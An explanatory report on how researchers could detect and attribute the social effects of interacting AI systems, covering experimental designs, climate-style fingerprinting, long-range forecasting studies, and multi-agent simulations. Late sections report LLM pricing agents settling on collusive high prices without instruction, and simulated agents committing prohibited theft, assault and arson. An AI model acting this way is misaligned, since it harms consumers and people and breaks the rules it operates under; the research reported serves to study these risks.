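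If all of the influence is national, the last term in the formula has the same value for every pupil. The data then look exactly as they would if there were no spillover and *a* were lower, so researchers can't distinguish the two cases however much data they collect from that experiment.

Researchers could instead compare different years, since the national share of people using writing assistants changes over time, but the curriculum and many other things change too. Online platforms sometimes solve this problem by switching a feature on and off for everyone at short intervals, which can work when an effect appears and fades within hours. The method wouldn't work for a slow effect on literacy, because a government can't switch writing assistants off for ten years to see whether literacy recovers.

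Many statistical methods assume that people are affected only by their neighbours in a network, such as their friends or trading partners. *Causal message-passing for experiments with unknown and general network interference* drops this assumption and offers a method for cases where nobody knows who influences whom. This would help with AI systems whose connections are hidden, but researchers would still need to control who gets the technology. Governments could do some of this by introducing their own AI services in different places at random times, although they control only part of what people use.

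### Separating interaction from use

Even if researchers overcame all this and showed that other people's use of writing assistants lowers Ana's score, they wouldn't have shown that interaction between AI systems lowers it. Schools might have cut composition lessons simply because pupils had assistants, and would have done so even if no employer used AI.

To find out whether two kinds of system have a joint effect, researchers have to vary both. In a two-by-two design, they assign separate labour markets at random to one of four conditions. For the job-application case, the invented percentages of school-leavers who write well unaided were:

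| | No screening assistants | Screening assistants |
|---|---|---|
| **No writing assistants** | 60% | 58% |
| **Writing assistants** | 55% | 40% |

The interaction term is the result with both systems, minus the results with each one alone, plus the result with neither:

interaction = Y(both) − Y(writing only) − Y(screening only) + Y(neither)

= 40 − 55 − 58 + 60 = −13

The term would be zero if the separate effects simply added up.

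An interaction is harder to measure than the average effect of either system, because the estimate combines the random error of four results. If the four conditions are the same size, the standard error is twice as large, so researchers need four times as many labour markets for the same precision. Each added system also doubles the number of conditions. Testing every combination of ten systems would take 1,024 conditions, more than four times the number of areas in the French experiment.

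The term can also depend on how researchers define "no interaction". Suppose each system alone cut the share who write well from 60% to 30%, and both together cut it to 15%. The formula would give +15, but a researcher working with proportions would find no interaction, because each system halves the share whether or not the other is present. The choice hardly matters in the job-application case. Combining the two losses as proportions predicts about 53%, almost the same as adding them in percentage points, so the shortfall is about 13 points either way.

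A large interaction term doesn't prove that the systems responded to each other either. Teachers might cope with one new technology but stop teaching composition when two arrive together. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could add a fifth condition that introduces both kinds of assistant but prevents the screening assistants from learning from new letters. If 50% of school-leavers then wrote well, instead of 40%, blocking that feedback would have removed 10 of the 13 points. The other three would have to come from something else, such as the teachers' response.

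### Dividing a joint effect between its causes

When both kinds of assistant are in use, the share who write well falls by 20 points. There is no single answer to how much of this fall the writing assistants caused.

If writing assistants arrive first, they lower the share by 5 points, and the screening assistants then lower it by another 15. If the screening assistants arrive first, they lower it by 2 points, and the writing assistants then lower it by another 18. The total drop is 20 points either way, but the amount credited to writing assistants is 5 or 18 points depending on the order. Measuring the four conditions more precisely wouldn't change this.

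The usual legal test, based on what would have happened without a particular product, doesn't divide the loss into shares either. Removing the writing assistants would restore 18 points and removing the screening assistants would restore 15, for a total of 33, which is more than the whole loss. For competing screening firms, the total is too low. Rivals would replace any one firm that was removed, so each firm's share would be zero.

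The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a joint effect by averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. It would assign 11.5 of the 20 points to writing assistants and 8.5 to screening assistants. This may be a fair way to divide a compensation bill, but the rule is a convention, and other reasonable rules would give different shares.

A regulator often needs to know what each available action would achieve rather than each product's share of the effect, and the two-by-two design shows this directly. Removing writing assistants would bring the figure back to 58%, and removing screening assistants would bring it back to 55%. Preventing the screening assistants from learning from new letters would bring it to 50%, and people could keep using both products.

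### How climate scientists work with a single history

Climate scientists cannot randomise either, since there is only one Earth, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has concluded that human activity caused more than half of the warming in recent decades. *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that such findings rest on a method called optimal fingerprinting.

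The method uses the fact that different causes leave different patterns. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, for example, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Scientists use climate models to simulate the pattern that each cause would produce, then find the combination of patterns that best fits the observations. *Uncertainties in the attribution of greenhouse gas warming* (2016) writes this as:

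y − v₀ = Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − vᵢ)

Here y is the observed climate, such as the temperature in each region and decade, and xᵢ is the simulated pattern for cause i. v₀ and vᵢ are the natural variability in the observations and in each simulated pattern. The scaling factor βᵢ stretches or shrinks each simulated pattern to match the observations. The regression gives less weight to patterns that natural variability tends to obscure.

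Scientists detect a cause if the confidence interval for its scaling factor lies entirely above zero, according to *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026). If the interval also includes one, the observed response is consistent with the simulated one. An interval from 0.7 to 1.2 would pass both tests. One from 0.3 to 0.6 would mean that the cause had a smaller effect than the models predicted.

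Social scientists could in principle do the same with literacy, using one pattern for AI, another for smartphones and another for changes in the curriculum. But they can't yet meet several of the method's requirements.

Climate scientists attribute changes using models that simulate each cause separately, and these models build on physical laws that held long before industrialisation. No model of society has a comparable foundation, and none can reliably simulate twenty years of schooling with and without chatbots. Researchers can attribute a change from observations alone, but *Detecting and Attributing Change in Climate and Complex Systems* (2022) warns that this requires strong assumptions about how natural variability relates to the change.

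**Showing that AI interaction caused a change requires a good estimate of natural variability.** Climate scientists run their models under preindustrial conditions to see how much the climate varies by itself. According to *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution* (2025), the standard method assumes that this simulated variability matches real variability. Even in climate science, discrepancies between the two can make the results less reliable. Social scientists have no such control runs and few long records. A test held every three years gives only ten results in three decades, too few to show how much scores usually drift over a decade. The long rise and later decline in IQ scores suggest that the drift can be large even without AI.

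**Effects that add up.** *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023) states that optimal fingerprinting depends critically on a linear response to each cause. This is the most serious obstacle here, because an interaction effect is the part of a change that exceeds or falls short of the sum of the separate effects. In the job-application case, the patterns for the two systems acting alone would account for 7 of the 20 points. The regression might then attribute the other 13 to whichever cause had a similar pattern. Researchers could include a separate pattern for the interaction, but they would first need a model that predicted that pattern correctly.

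**The patterns of different causes must differ enough to tell apart.** According to *Uncertainties in the attribution of greenhouse gas warming*, closely correlated patterns lead to very wide margins of error. In a regression with two causes, a correlation of 0.9 between their patterns makes the standard error of each scaling factor about 2.3 times as large as with uncorrelated patterns. Chatbots and smartphones affect many of the same people, and both spread fastest among young people, so their effects on test scores may be hard to separate.

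Social scientists can partly address the last of these problems by choosing outcomes that would differ depending on which explanation is right. Some patterns, like the one in the French IQ scores, fit more than one explanation. If screening assistants are part of the cause, writing should decline more among people entering occupations where employers use them than among people of the same age entering other occupations. A change in the school curriculum would affect both groups. This comparison can't provide a scaling factor, and it will miss any effect that both groups share. It is more convincing if researchers write down the expected pattern before they see the data.

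## How well experts forecast slow social change

A regulator who wants to act before a harm has built up needs forecasts that reach years or decades ahead. There is little direct evidence on whether anyone can make them accurately, because they can't be checked until that time has passed.

The best available test is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected these as a sideline to a larger project on forecasts of one to five years, and few people expected the 25-year forecasts to show any skill.

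### A test that took 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were difficult but answerable. Naming the US president 25 years ahead was too hard, and judging whether Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear weapon was too easy. They therefore chose two slow variables for which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years: whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon, and whether its borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

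The lists also left out countries where a change was barely conceivable. Each year's nuclear list had 21 candidates, and over 25 years the event happened in 5 of the 42 cases (India on one list, Pakistan and North Korea on both). Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases.

Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as nuclear specialists. Nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists on borders, which the 1988 exercise didn't cover. The others were highly educated generalists. Everyone chose probabilities from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and spent roughly a minute on each country.

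The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. These were the average scores:

| | Nuclear, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
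|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always forecasting the average rate of change | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always forecasting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Both groups beat the simple rules at 10 and 25 years. The rule based on the average rate of change was harder to beat than it looks, because nobody could have known that average in advance.

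Specialists clearly outperformed generalists only on nuclear weapons. They gave an average probability of 72% to the nuclear events that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists. Specialists were also wrong less often when they thought an event more likely than not (23% of the time, against 45% for generalists). On borders, the two groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. Specialists gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average probability of 37%, and generalists gave them 41%.

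### Why specialists did better on nuclear weapons than on borders

The most plausible explanation Tetlock and colleagues offer is that the science behind nuclear forecasts is better. Engineers know what it takes to build a bomb, but political scientists have no comparable account of what makes borders change. A nuclear specialist could forecast fairly well by asking whether a country had a weapons programme, whether it feared for its existence, and whether allies could reassure it or outside pressure could stop it. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

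The study covered only two topics, so luck could explain its results. Tetlock and colleagues concede to sceptics that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also list small samples, a crude measure of expertise and hurried answers as limitations. The probability scale was too coarse for rare events, and 65% of all answers were zero.

The ranking could have changed if one event had turned out differently. The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which specialists thought less likely than generalists did. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, specialists would have scored worse on that question (0.85) than generalists (0.73).

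Questions about interacting AI systems probably resemble the border questions more than the nuclear ones. The theories of gradual disempowerment and declining quality suggest a direction of change but no reliable size or date. These changes also have no equivalent of a weapons programme, which must come first and which satellites can photograph. We should therefore expect less from AI specialists than the nuclear results might suggest.

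On both topics, the average of many people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, and averaging helped most with 25-year forecasts. A panel's average is therefore a better guide than one prominent expert, although averaging can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares.

### How small risks add up

Long-range forecasts often go wrong in the arithmetic. If an event has probability f in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − f. If the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

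P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63.4% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of happening at least once in a century. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is 1%.

A subtler mistake is to start from a short-term probability and raise it too little for longer periods. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance within five years should, if the risk is constant, give it 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters did raise their probabilities for longer periods, but when their five-year figure was 10% or more, they mostly raised it by less than a constant risk implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk figures.

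The formula can also give misleading results because it assumes that the risk is known and constant. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of the event happening within a century is only about 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and the event never happens.

A gradual decline differs from an event that has the same chance of happening every year. If 60% of school-leavers write well and the share falls by half a point a year, it will stay above 50% for almost two decades and then drop below. The chance of crossing 50% is close to zero in most years and close to one at the end. Forecasters therefore need to say whether they mean a sudden event or a steady trend.

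### Why older forecasts are hard to score

People have published long-range forecasts for many decades. Luke Muehlhauser tried to learn from them for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that they teach us little, mostly because nobody can score them fairly.

Many forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another from that year was that there would be a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone can check the 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

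Even a precise forecast can't be checked if the data it refers to are no longer available. A 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A forecast about writing skills could easily run into the same problem if the education ministry replaces the test.

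Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly if they gave each one 90%. We usually can't tell how difficult the predictions were, because nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted at the time. Even the best-known exercises seem never to have included a check of their results, which gave participants little reason to be careful.

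Muehlhauser found no large, varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided these problems. Tetlock's 25-year results, which came later, avoid most of them but cover only two topics.

### What experts expect AI to do to society

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel that records forecasts about AI that people can check later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first results. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments), and some surveys also include members of the public.

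Several questions go beyond what AI systems can do:

- **Work.** The website Aigazine reports that panel members expect people to use AI in 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4%.
- **Relationships.** According to the same report, they expect 15% of adults to use AI companions by 2030 and 30% by 2040.
- **Politics and security.** The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about losses from cybercrime and whether democracy would weaken in any of the ten largest economies.

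The broadest question is how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards count as a "technology of the decade" and the rise of humans as a "technology of the epoch". Both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates between summer 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The scale measures only the size of the effect, so two people could give the same answer while one expects longer lives and the other expects people to lose their influence over government.

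Even careful panels have trouble with questions about slow social change. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* include a correction to one result because the original report had not properly presented a "metaprediction" question, which asks people to forecast what the panel itself will later judge. Forecasting people's opinions is different from forecasting what will happen, particularly if AI also changes those opinions.

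The forecasts for 2030 and 2040 can't be checked yet, so nobody knows how accurately the panel predicts social effects. Other surveys of the panel focus more on the technology and the companies that build it. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covered AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the building of very large computing facilities. Even if the panel forecasts progress in AI well, its forecasts of social change could still be wrong.

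An AI capability and its social effect are separate events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They distinguish when such a system exists, when many people use it, and when it measurably changes society. AI researchers usually forecast the first and economists the last, so an AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

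In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. In a survey one year earlier, the median dates were 2060 and 2164. The forecasts are not a sound basis for planning, because they moved by 13 and 48 years between the two surveys.

Better forecasts of AI capabilities may not do much to improve forecasts of social change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening assistant good enough to replace recruiters has a 90% chance of existing by 2030. If it exists, the chance that most employers adopt it is 60%, and if they do, the chance of a measurable fall in writing skills is 40%. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 22%. Certainty that the assistant will exist would raise this only to 24%, because most of the uncertainty is about how employers, schools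 and applicants will respond.

In their review, Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of economic forecasts about AI as "low", because different disciplines disagree and nobody has a good understanding of how AI will spread. The rating describes the forecasts' consistency, not their accuracy. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which the researchers checked and revised. The review summarizes the debate usefully but contains no new data.

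### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might help fill this gap because they can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, but early claims that they matched the best human forecasters didn't hold up. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main flaws in the studies behind those claims. Some studies used too few questions. Others asked about events the model had already read about in training, or let it find articles published after the event.

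A test called ForecastBench avoids this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. In summer 2024, superforecasters as a group had a Brier score of 0.096. The combined forecast of ordinary members of the public scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 0.122. Older models scored above 0.2. (These numbers aren't comparable with those for nuclear weapons and borders, because the questions differ in difficulty.)

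Those models are now more than two years old. Scores on ForecastBench improved along with models' general ability, so current systems have probably narrowed the gap with superforecasters and may have closed it.

It is much less clear whether this skill extends to slow outcomes. Lee and colleagues give the example of forecasting whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight within about six months. A model can learn from the answer to that question within months, but the answer to a question about literacy in 2046 won't be available for twenty years.

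Researchers can't easily use past events to test how well a current model forecasts slow change, because its training data already includes the outcomes. To test forecasts of border changes from 1997 to 2022, they could train a model only on text written before 1997, but there is far less of it, so that model would be weaker than the one they want to test.

Language models also tend to give probabilities that contradict one another, for example when asked about the same event before and after a given date. This matters more for long-term forecasts, where the probabilities at 5, 10 and 25 years have to be consistent. If many institutions rely on forecasts from the same few models, they will also share those models' mistakes.

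### Substitutes for waiting decades

**Conditional forecasts** estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because a decision-maker can't tell from a plain forecast, such as a 20% chance of some event, whether any policy would change that figure.

Splitting a forecast into conditions also exposes disagreements that matter for policy between people who give the same overall probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other reverses the two numbers.

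A forecast of what will happen if a policy is adopted doesn't necessarily show the policy's effect. A ministry is more likely to ban writing assistants in schools if writing is already getting worse, so a good forecaster might expect lower writing scores with a ban than without one, even if the ban would help. Assigning the ban to districts by lottery would solve this. Without a lottery, people can only score the forecast for the policy the government chose.

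**Scenarios** describe a possible future in detail without claiming it will happen. Military planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AGI forecasts the same way. This is reasonable when preparation takes few resources and is useful in several futures. But a scenario can't be right or wrong, so writing more of them doesn't show which to believe, and vivid details can make an unlikely story feel plausible. Simulations with many AI agents can generate large numbers of scenarios, but the simulations have the same limitation unless researchers check them against real data.

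The third substitute is to score forecasts early. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide platform that would collect predictions from people and AI systems. For claims that would take decades to settle, it would use interim measures that stand in for the final outcome. It would also use peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Zhang and colleagues say the platform should label such scores as provisional. Nobody has tested the full system.

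Peer prediction could reward everyone for making the same mistake. An interim measure works only if it tracks the final outcome, and for interacting AI systems that link is often disputed. For example, a drop in essay assignments may predict worse writing, or it may mean that schools have found a better way to teach writing. Leading indicators have the same problem.

Early scores may be more useful for choosing forecasters than for settling claims. In Tetlock's data, nuclear specialists were more accurate than generalists from the start, and their accuracy declined more slowly. But choosing specialists makes little difference for the longest forecasts, since they put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at 40% and generalists put it at 42%.

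### Questions about interacting AI that people could score

A forecasting question is precise enough if people who dislike the answer would still agree on what the answer is. "Will AI systems erode human agency?" fails this test because there is no agreed measure of agency. Questions about how often AI systems interact can pass it. For example, an auditor could sample job applications and count how many one AI system wrote and another rejected before any person read them.

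Questions about slow outcomes can pass too, provided that someone commits to keep measuring in the same way. Here is one for the country in the job-application case:

> In May 2036, will fewer than 50% of 18-year-olds pass the 2026 national writing test? A random sample of at least 5,000 will take it under supervision and without AI. Examiners will mark their scripts alongside unlabelled scripts from 2026, to keep the standard constant. The question is void if fewer than 70% of those selected take part.

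This question concerns detection only. A question about attribution needs an experiment that can answer it, such as the two-by-two design:

> From January 2028, a trial will randomly assign 400 local labour markets to writing assistants, screening assistants, both or neither. In January 2033, will the estimated interaction term for the share of school-leavers who write well unaided be −5 percentage points or lower? The question is void if the trial doesn't start by the end of 2028 or loses more than a fifth of its labour markets.

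If the areas' results have a standard deviation of 10 points, the interaction term has a standard error of 2 points. If there were no interaction, an estimate of −5 or lower would occur less than 1% of the time. The trial would need more areas than the 235 in the French job-search experiment, and it would still miss any effect that spreads across the whole country.

For both questions, the organisers should publish a simple baseline, such as an extension of the existing trend, so that people can later judge how difficult the forecast was. They should also ask about many countries, because a single outcome is weak evidence of anyone's skill. But if most of the countries use assistants built on the same few models, 40 countries would provide less evidence than 40 independent cases.

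## Laboratory experiments and simulations with many AI agents

Researchers can build a population of AI agents and run its history many times, which is impossible with a real country. They can change one thing, such as the model behind the agents, and keep everything else the same. They also get results in days instead of decades. However, a few dozen agents exchanging messages for a week are very different from a society.

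### How a group of models settles on a convention

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models form conventions without being told to. They repeatedly paired two agents at random from 24 copies of one model, and each agent in the pair picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see only their own last five rounds, and their instructions didn't mention a group.

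With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using a single letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than chance would explain, even when individual agents had no preference. The researchers traced how this happened in Llama 3.1, using a two-letter version of the game (Q and M). On its first turn, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with choosing at random. After one round, agents almost always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, whichever letter it was.

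The difference appeared after two failures. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q in only 45%. By the third round, 56% of choices were M. Each choice of M also made later matches on M more likely, so the gap grew until every agent used it. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

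The researchers then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In similar experiments with people, the figure was about 25%. These results give some experimental support to Darius and colleagues' worry that a few agents could steer many, but the number needed is hard to predict.

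Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games, so what looks like a new convention could be reproduced from that data. When they described the rules to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge.

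In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models play as if they had a single opponent. If agents had stuck to their first successful letter, as the textbook advises, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. The textbook also gives no reason to prefer M or to give in to a minority.

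The reply is convincing on that last point. The source of the behaviour hardly matters for predicting how AI systems will affect one another, because the models that companies deploy were trained on the same textbooks. It matters much more if researchers want to use models as stand-ins for people.

### Agents that shop for people

Choosing a letter has no consequences for anyone, but choosing a supplier does. At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. In the larger version, 100 customer agents tried to order particular dishes from 300 restaurants, each with its own agent. A second market offered building contractors. The researchers ran each experiment five times and measured what each customer gained:

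gain = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the order met all of the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the dishes requested.

When the researchers gave each customer agent the three best-matching restaurants, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total gain. Agents could easily get details missing from a restaurant's listing by asking for them, which is one of the benefits economists hope such markets will bring.

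Outcomes were worse when agents had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model also favoured whichever business made the first offer. Agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for being first, although it was only 4.5-fold with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market.

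A restaurant with such customers would earn more by replying faster than by cooking better. Over several years, this could lower the quality of what people can buy, even though every customer agent is trying to help its customer. The experiment didn't test whether this would happen, because its businesses couldn't learn from past sales or change what they offered.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

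Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did let the sellers learn. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. In the main experiment, two programs each chose one of 15 prices in every round. Each kept a table of how much profit it expected in the long run from charging price p after the two firms had charged prices s in the previous round. After each round, it updated one entry:

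new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here α determines how much a single round changes the estimate, and δ is the weight given to future profit. The last term is the program's highest estimate of value for the next round, given the prices s′ the firms have just charged. The programs chose many prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value in the table.

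To measure the result, the researchers compared average profit π with profit under full competition (π_N) and under a monopoly (π_M):

profit gain = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

The gain is 0 if firms compete fully and 1 if they charge monopoly prices. It was typically between 0.7 and 0.9 with two firms, and fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High profits could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. The researchers checked this by forcing one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price in response, both prices stayed low for a few rounds, and then they climbed back. The response usually made the original cut unprofitable. Nobody had programmed this punishment, and the firms' programs couldn't communicate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for high prices that arise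 without any human design to collude.

These programs learned slowly. In a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 rounds, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about eight years at one every five minutes. This gave critics a reason to doubt that the result mattered for real shops.

Language models remove much of that objection because their training already covers a lot about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents based on these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. The original experiments lasted only 300 rounds. The paper identified the agents' concern about starting a price war as one contributing factor. Apparently harmless phrases in the instructions also substantially affected how high prices went.

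The result also appears in settings where firms don't set prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) used a market with several products in which firms choose how much to produce, and the agents divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues extended their findings to auctions.

All of these markets are much simpler than real ones, with few sellers and a formula that determines how much customers buy at each price. The experiments show that sellers can end up with high prices without agreeing to them. But only field data, such as prices at petrol stations that adopt pricing software, can show how much shoppers pay as a result.

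### Learning from other models' text

AI systems can also influence one another indirectly, when one system's output becomes part of another's input. In Hammond and colleagues' test with rewritten news articles, each rewriting reduced the number of correct answers a model still gave by roughly 6%. A similar loss can occur when each new generation of models is trained on text from the previous one.

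Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a phrase appears in one text out of 1,000, and a new model learns from 1,000 texts that the old model wrote. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is:

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37%

When each model learns only from text generated by the previous one, a phrase missing from that text is lost to the new model and every later model in the chain. Errors also accumulate. In the best-known example, the ninth generation of a small language model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Quality declined much less when each generation's training data included 10% of the original human text.

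Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared two policies. Under the first, each generation's output replaces all earlier data, and under the second, it joins a growing pile that still includes the human text. In a simple statistical model, suppose one round of training adds an error of e. With replacement, the error after n generations is n × e. With accumulation, it is at most:

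e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65e

The terms shrink because each new batch is a smaller share of the accumulated data. After ten generations, the error is 10e under replacement and about 1.5e under accumulation, even though human text is then only a tenth of the accumulated data. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

Accumulating data is closer to what developers do, so a total collapse like the one in the 2024 experiment seems unlikely as long as they keep human text in the training data. The reply doesn't rule out smaller losses, such as less variety in what the models write.

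Recent measurements suggest that AI models' answers already vary little. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave many models the same open-ended requests. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means practically the same content. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver.

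Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test results, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Errors from different companies' models may therefore cancel out much less than the independent errors in the railway example.

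Neither study shows that the models became similar by learning from each other. They may have learned from the same books and websites, or their developers may have used the same training methods. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without text written by other models to separate these causes.

### Populations that run for days

Experiments with markets and letter games restrict what agents can do. Other simulations leave agents largely to themselves, but researchers have run most of these only once, so nobody can tell whether a result is a regular pattern or an accident.

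Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran the same world of 50 agents ten times, for about 700 hours in total. The agents all used the same model but had different personalities and kept their own memories. They had no task, and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats.

In all ten worlds, agents contacted many others at first, then kept talking to only a few. Of 37 measures of the agents' behaviour and social network, 32 were stable across runs. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten worlds were 2.7 times as common as expected from how sociable each agent was.

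Repeated runs provide an estimate of how much this artificial society varies by itself, much as control runs do for climate scientists.

The stability had limits. Agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air made more connections and kept more partners than those in the original worlds. Pairs recurred more often than expected by chance only with the original model and the original set of personalities.

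Alisch and colleagues also gave some agents another agent's memory while leaving their personality descriptions unchanged. This moved the recipients' scores on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way toward the other agent's, slightly further than swapping the personality descriptions did. All twenty comparisons involved the same strongly authoritarian agent, so the figure may not apply to milder differences. Still, a safety test at release examines an agent before it has any experience, and its behaviour could drift for months afterward as its memory grows, even if the model doesn't change.

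Agents in the *Emergence World* simulation had more at stake. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, who work for the company that built the platform, ran five worlds of ten agents for 15 days. The agents needed energy to stay alive and could vote on laws. They also had tools for theft, assault and arson, which the rules prohibited. Everything except the underlying model was the same in each world:

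| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Frequent votes and no recorded crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes rose throughout |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but little coordination |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence, and every agent dead within four days |
| All four models | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

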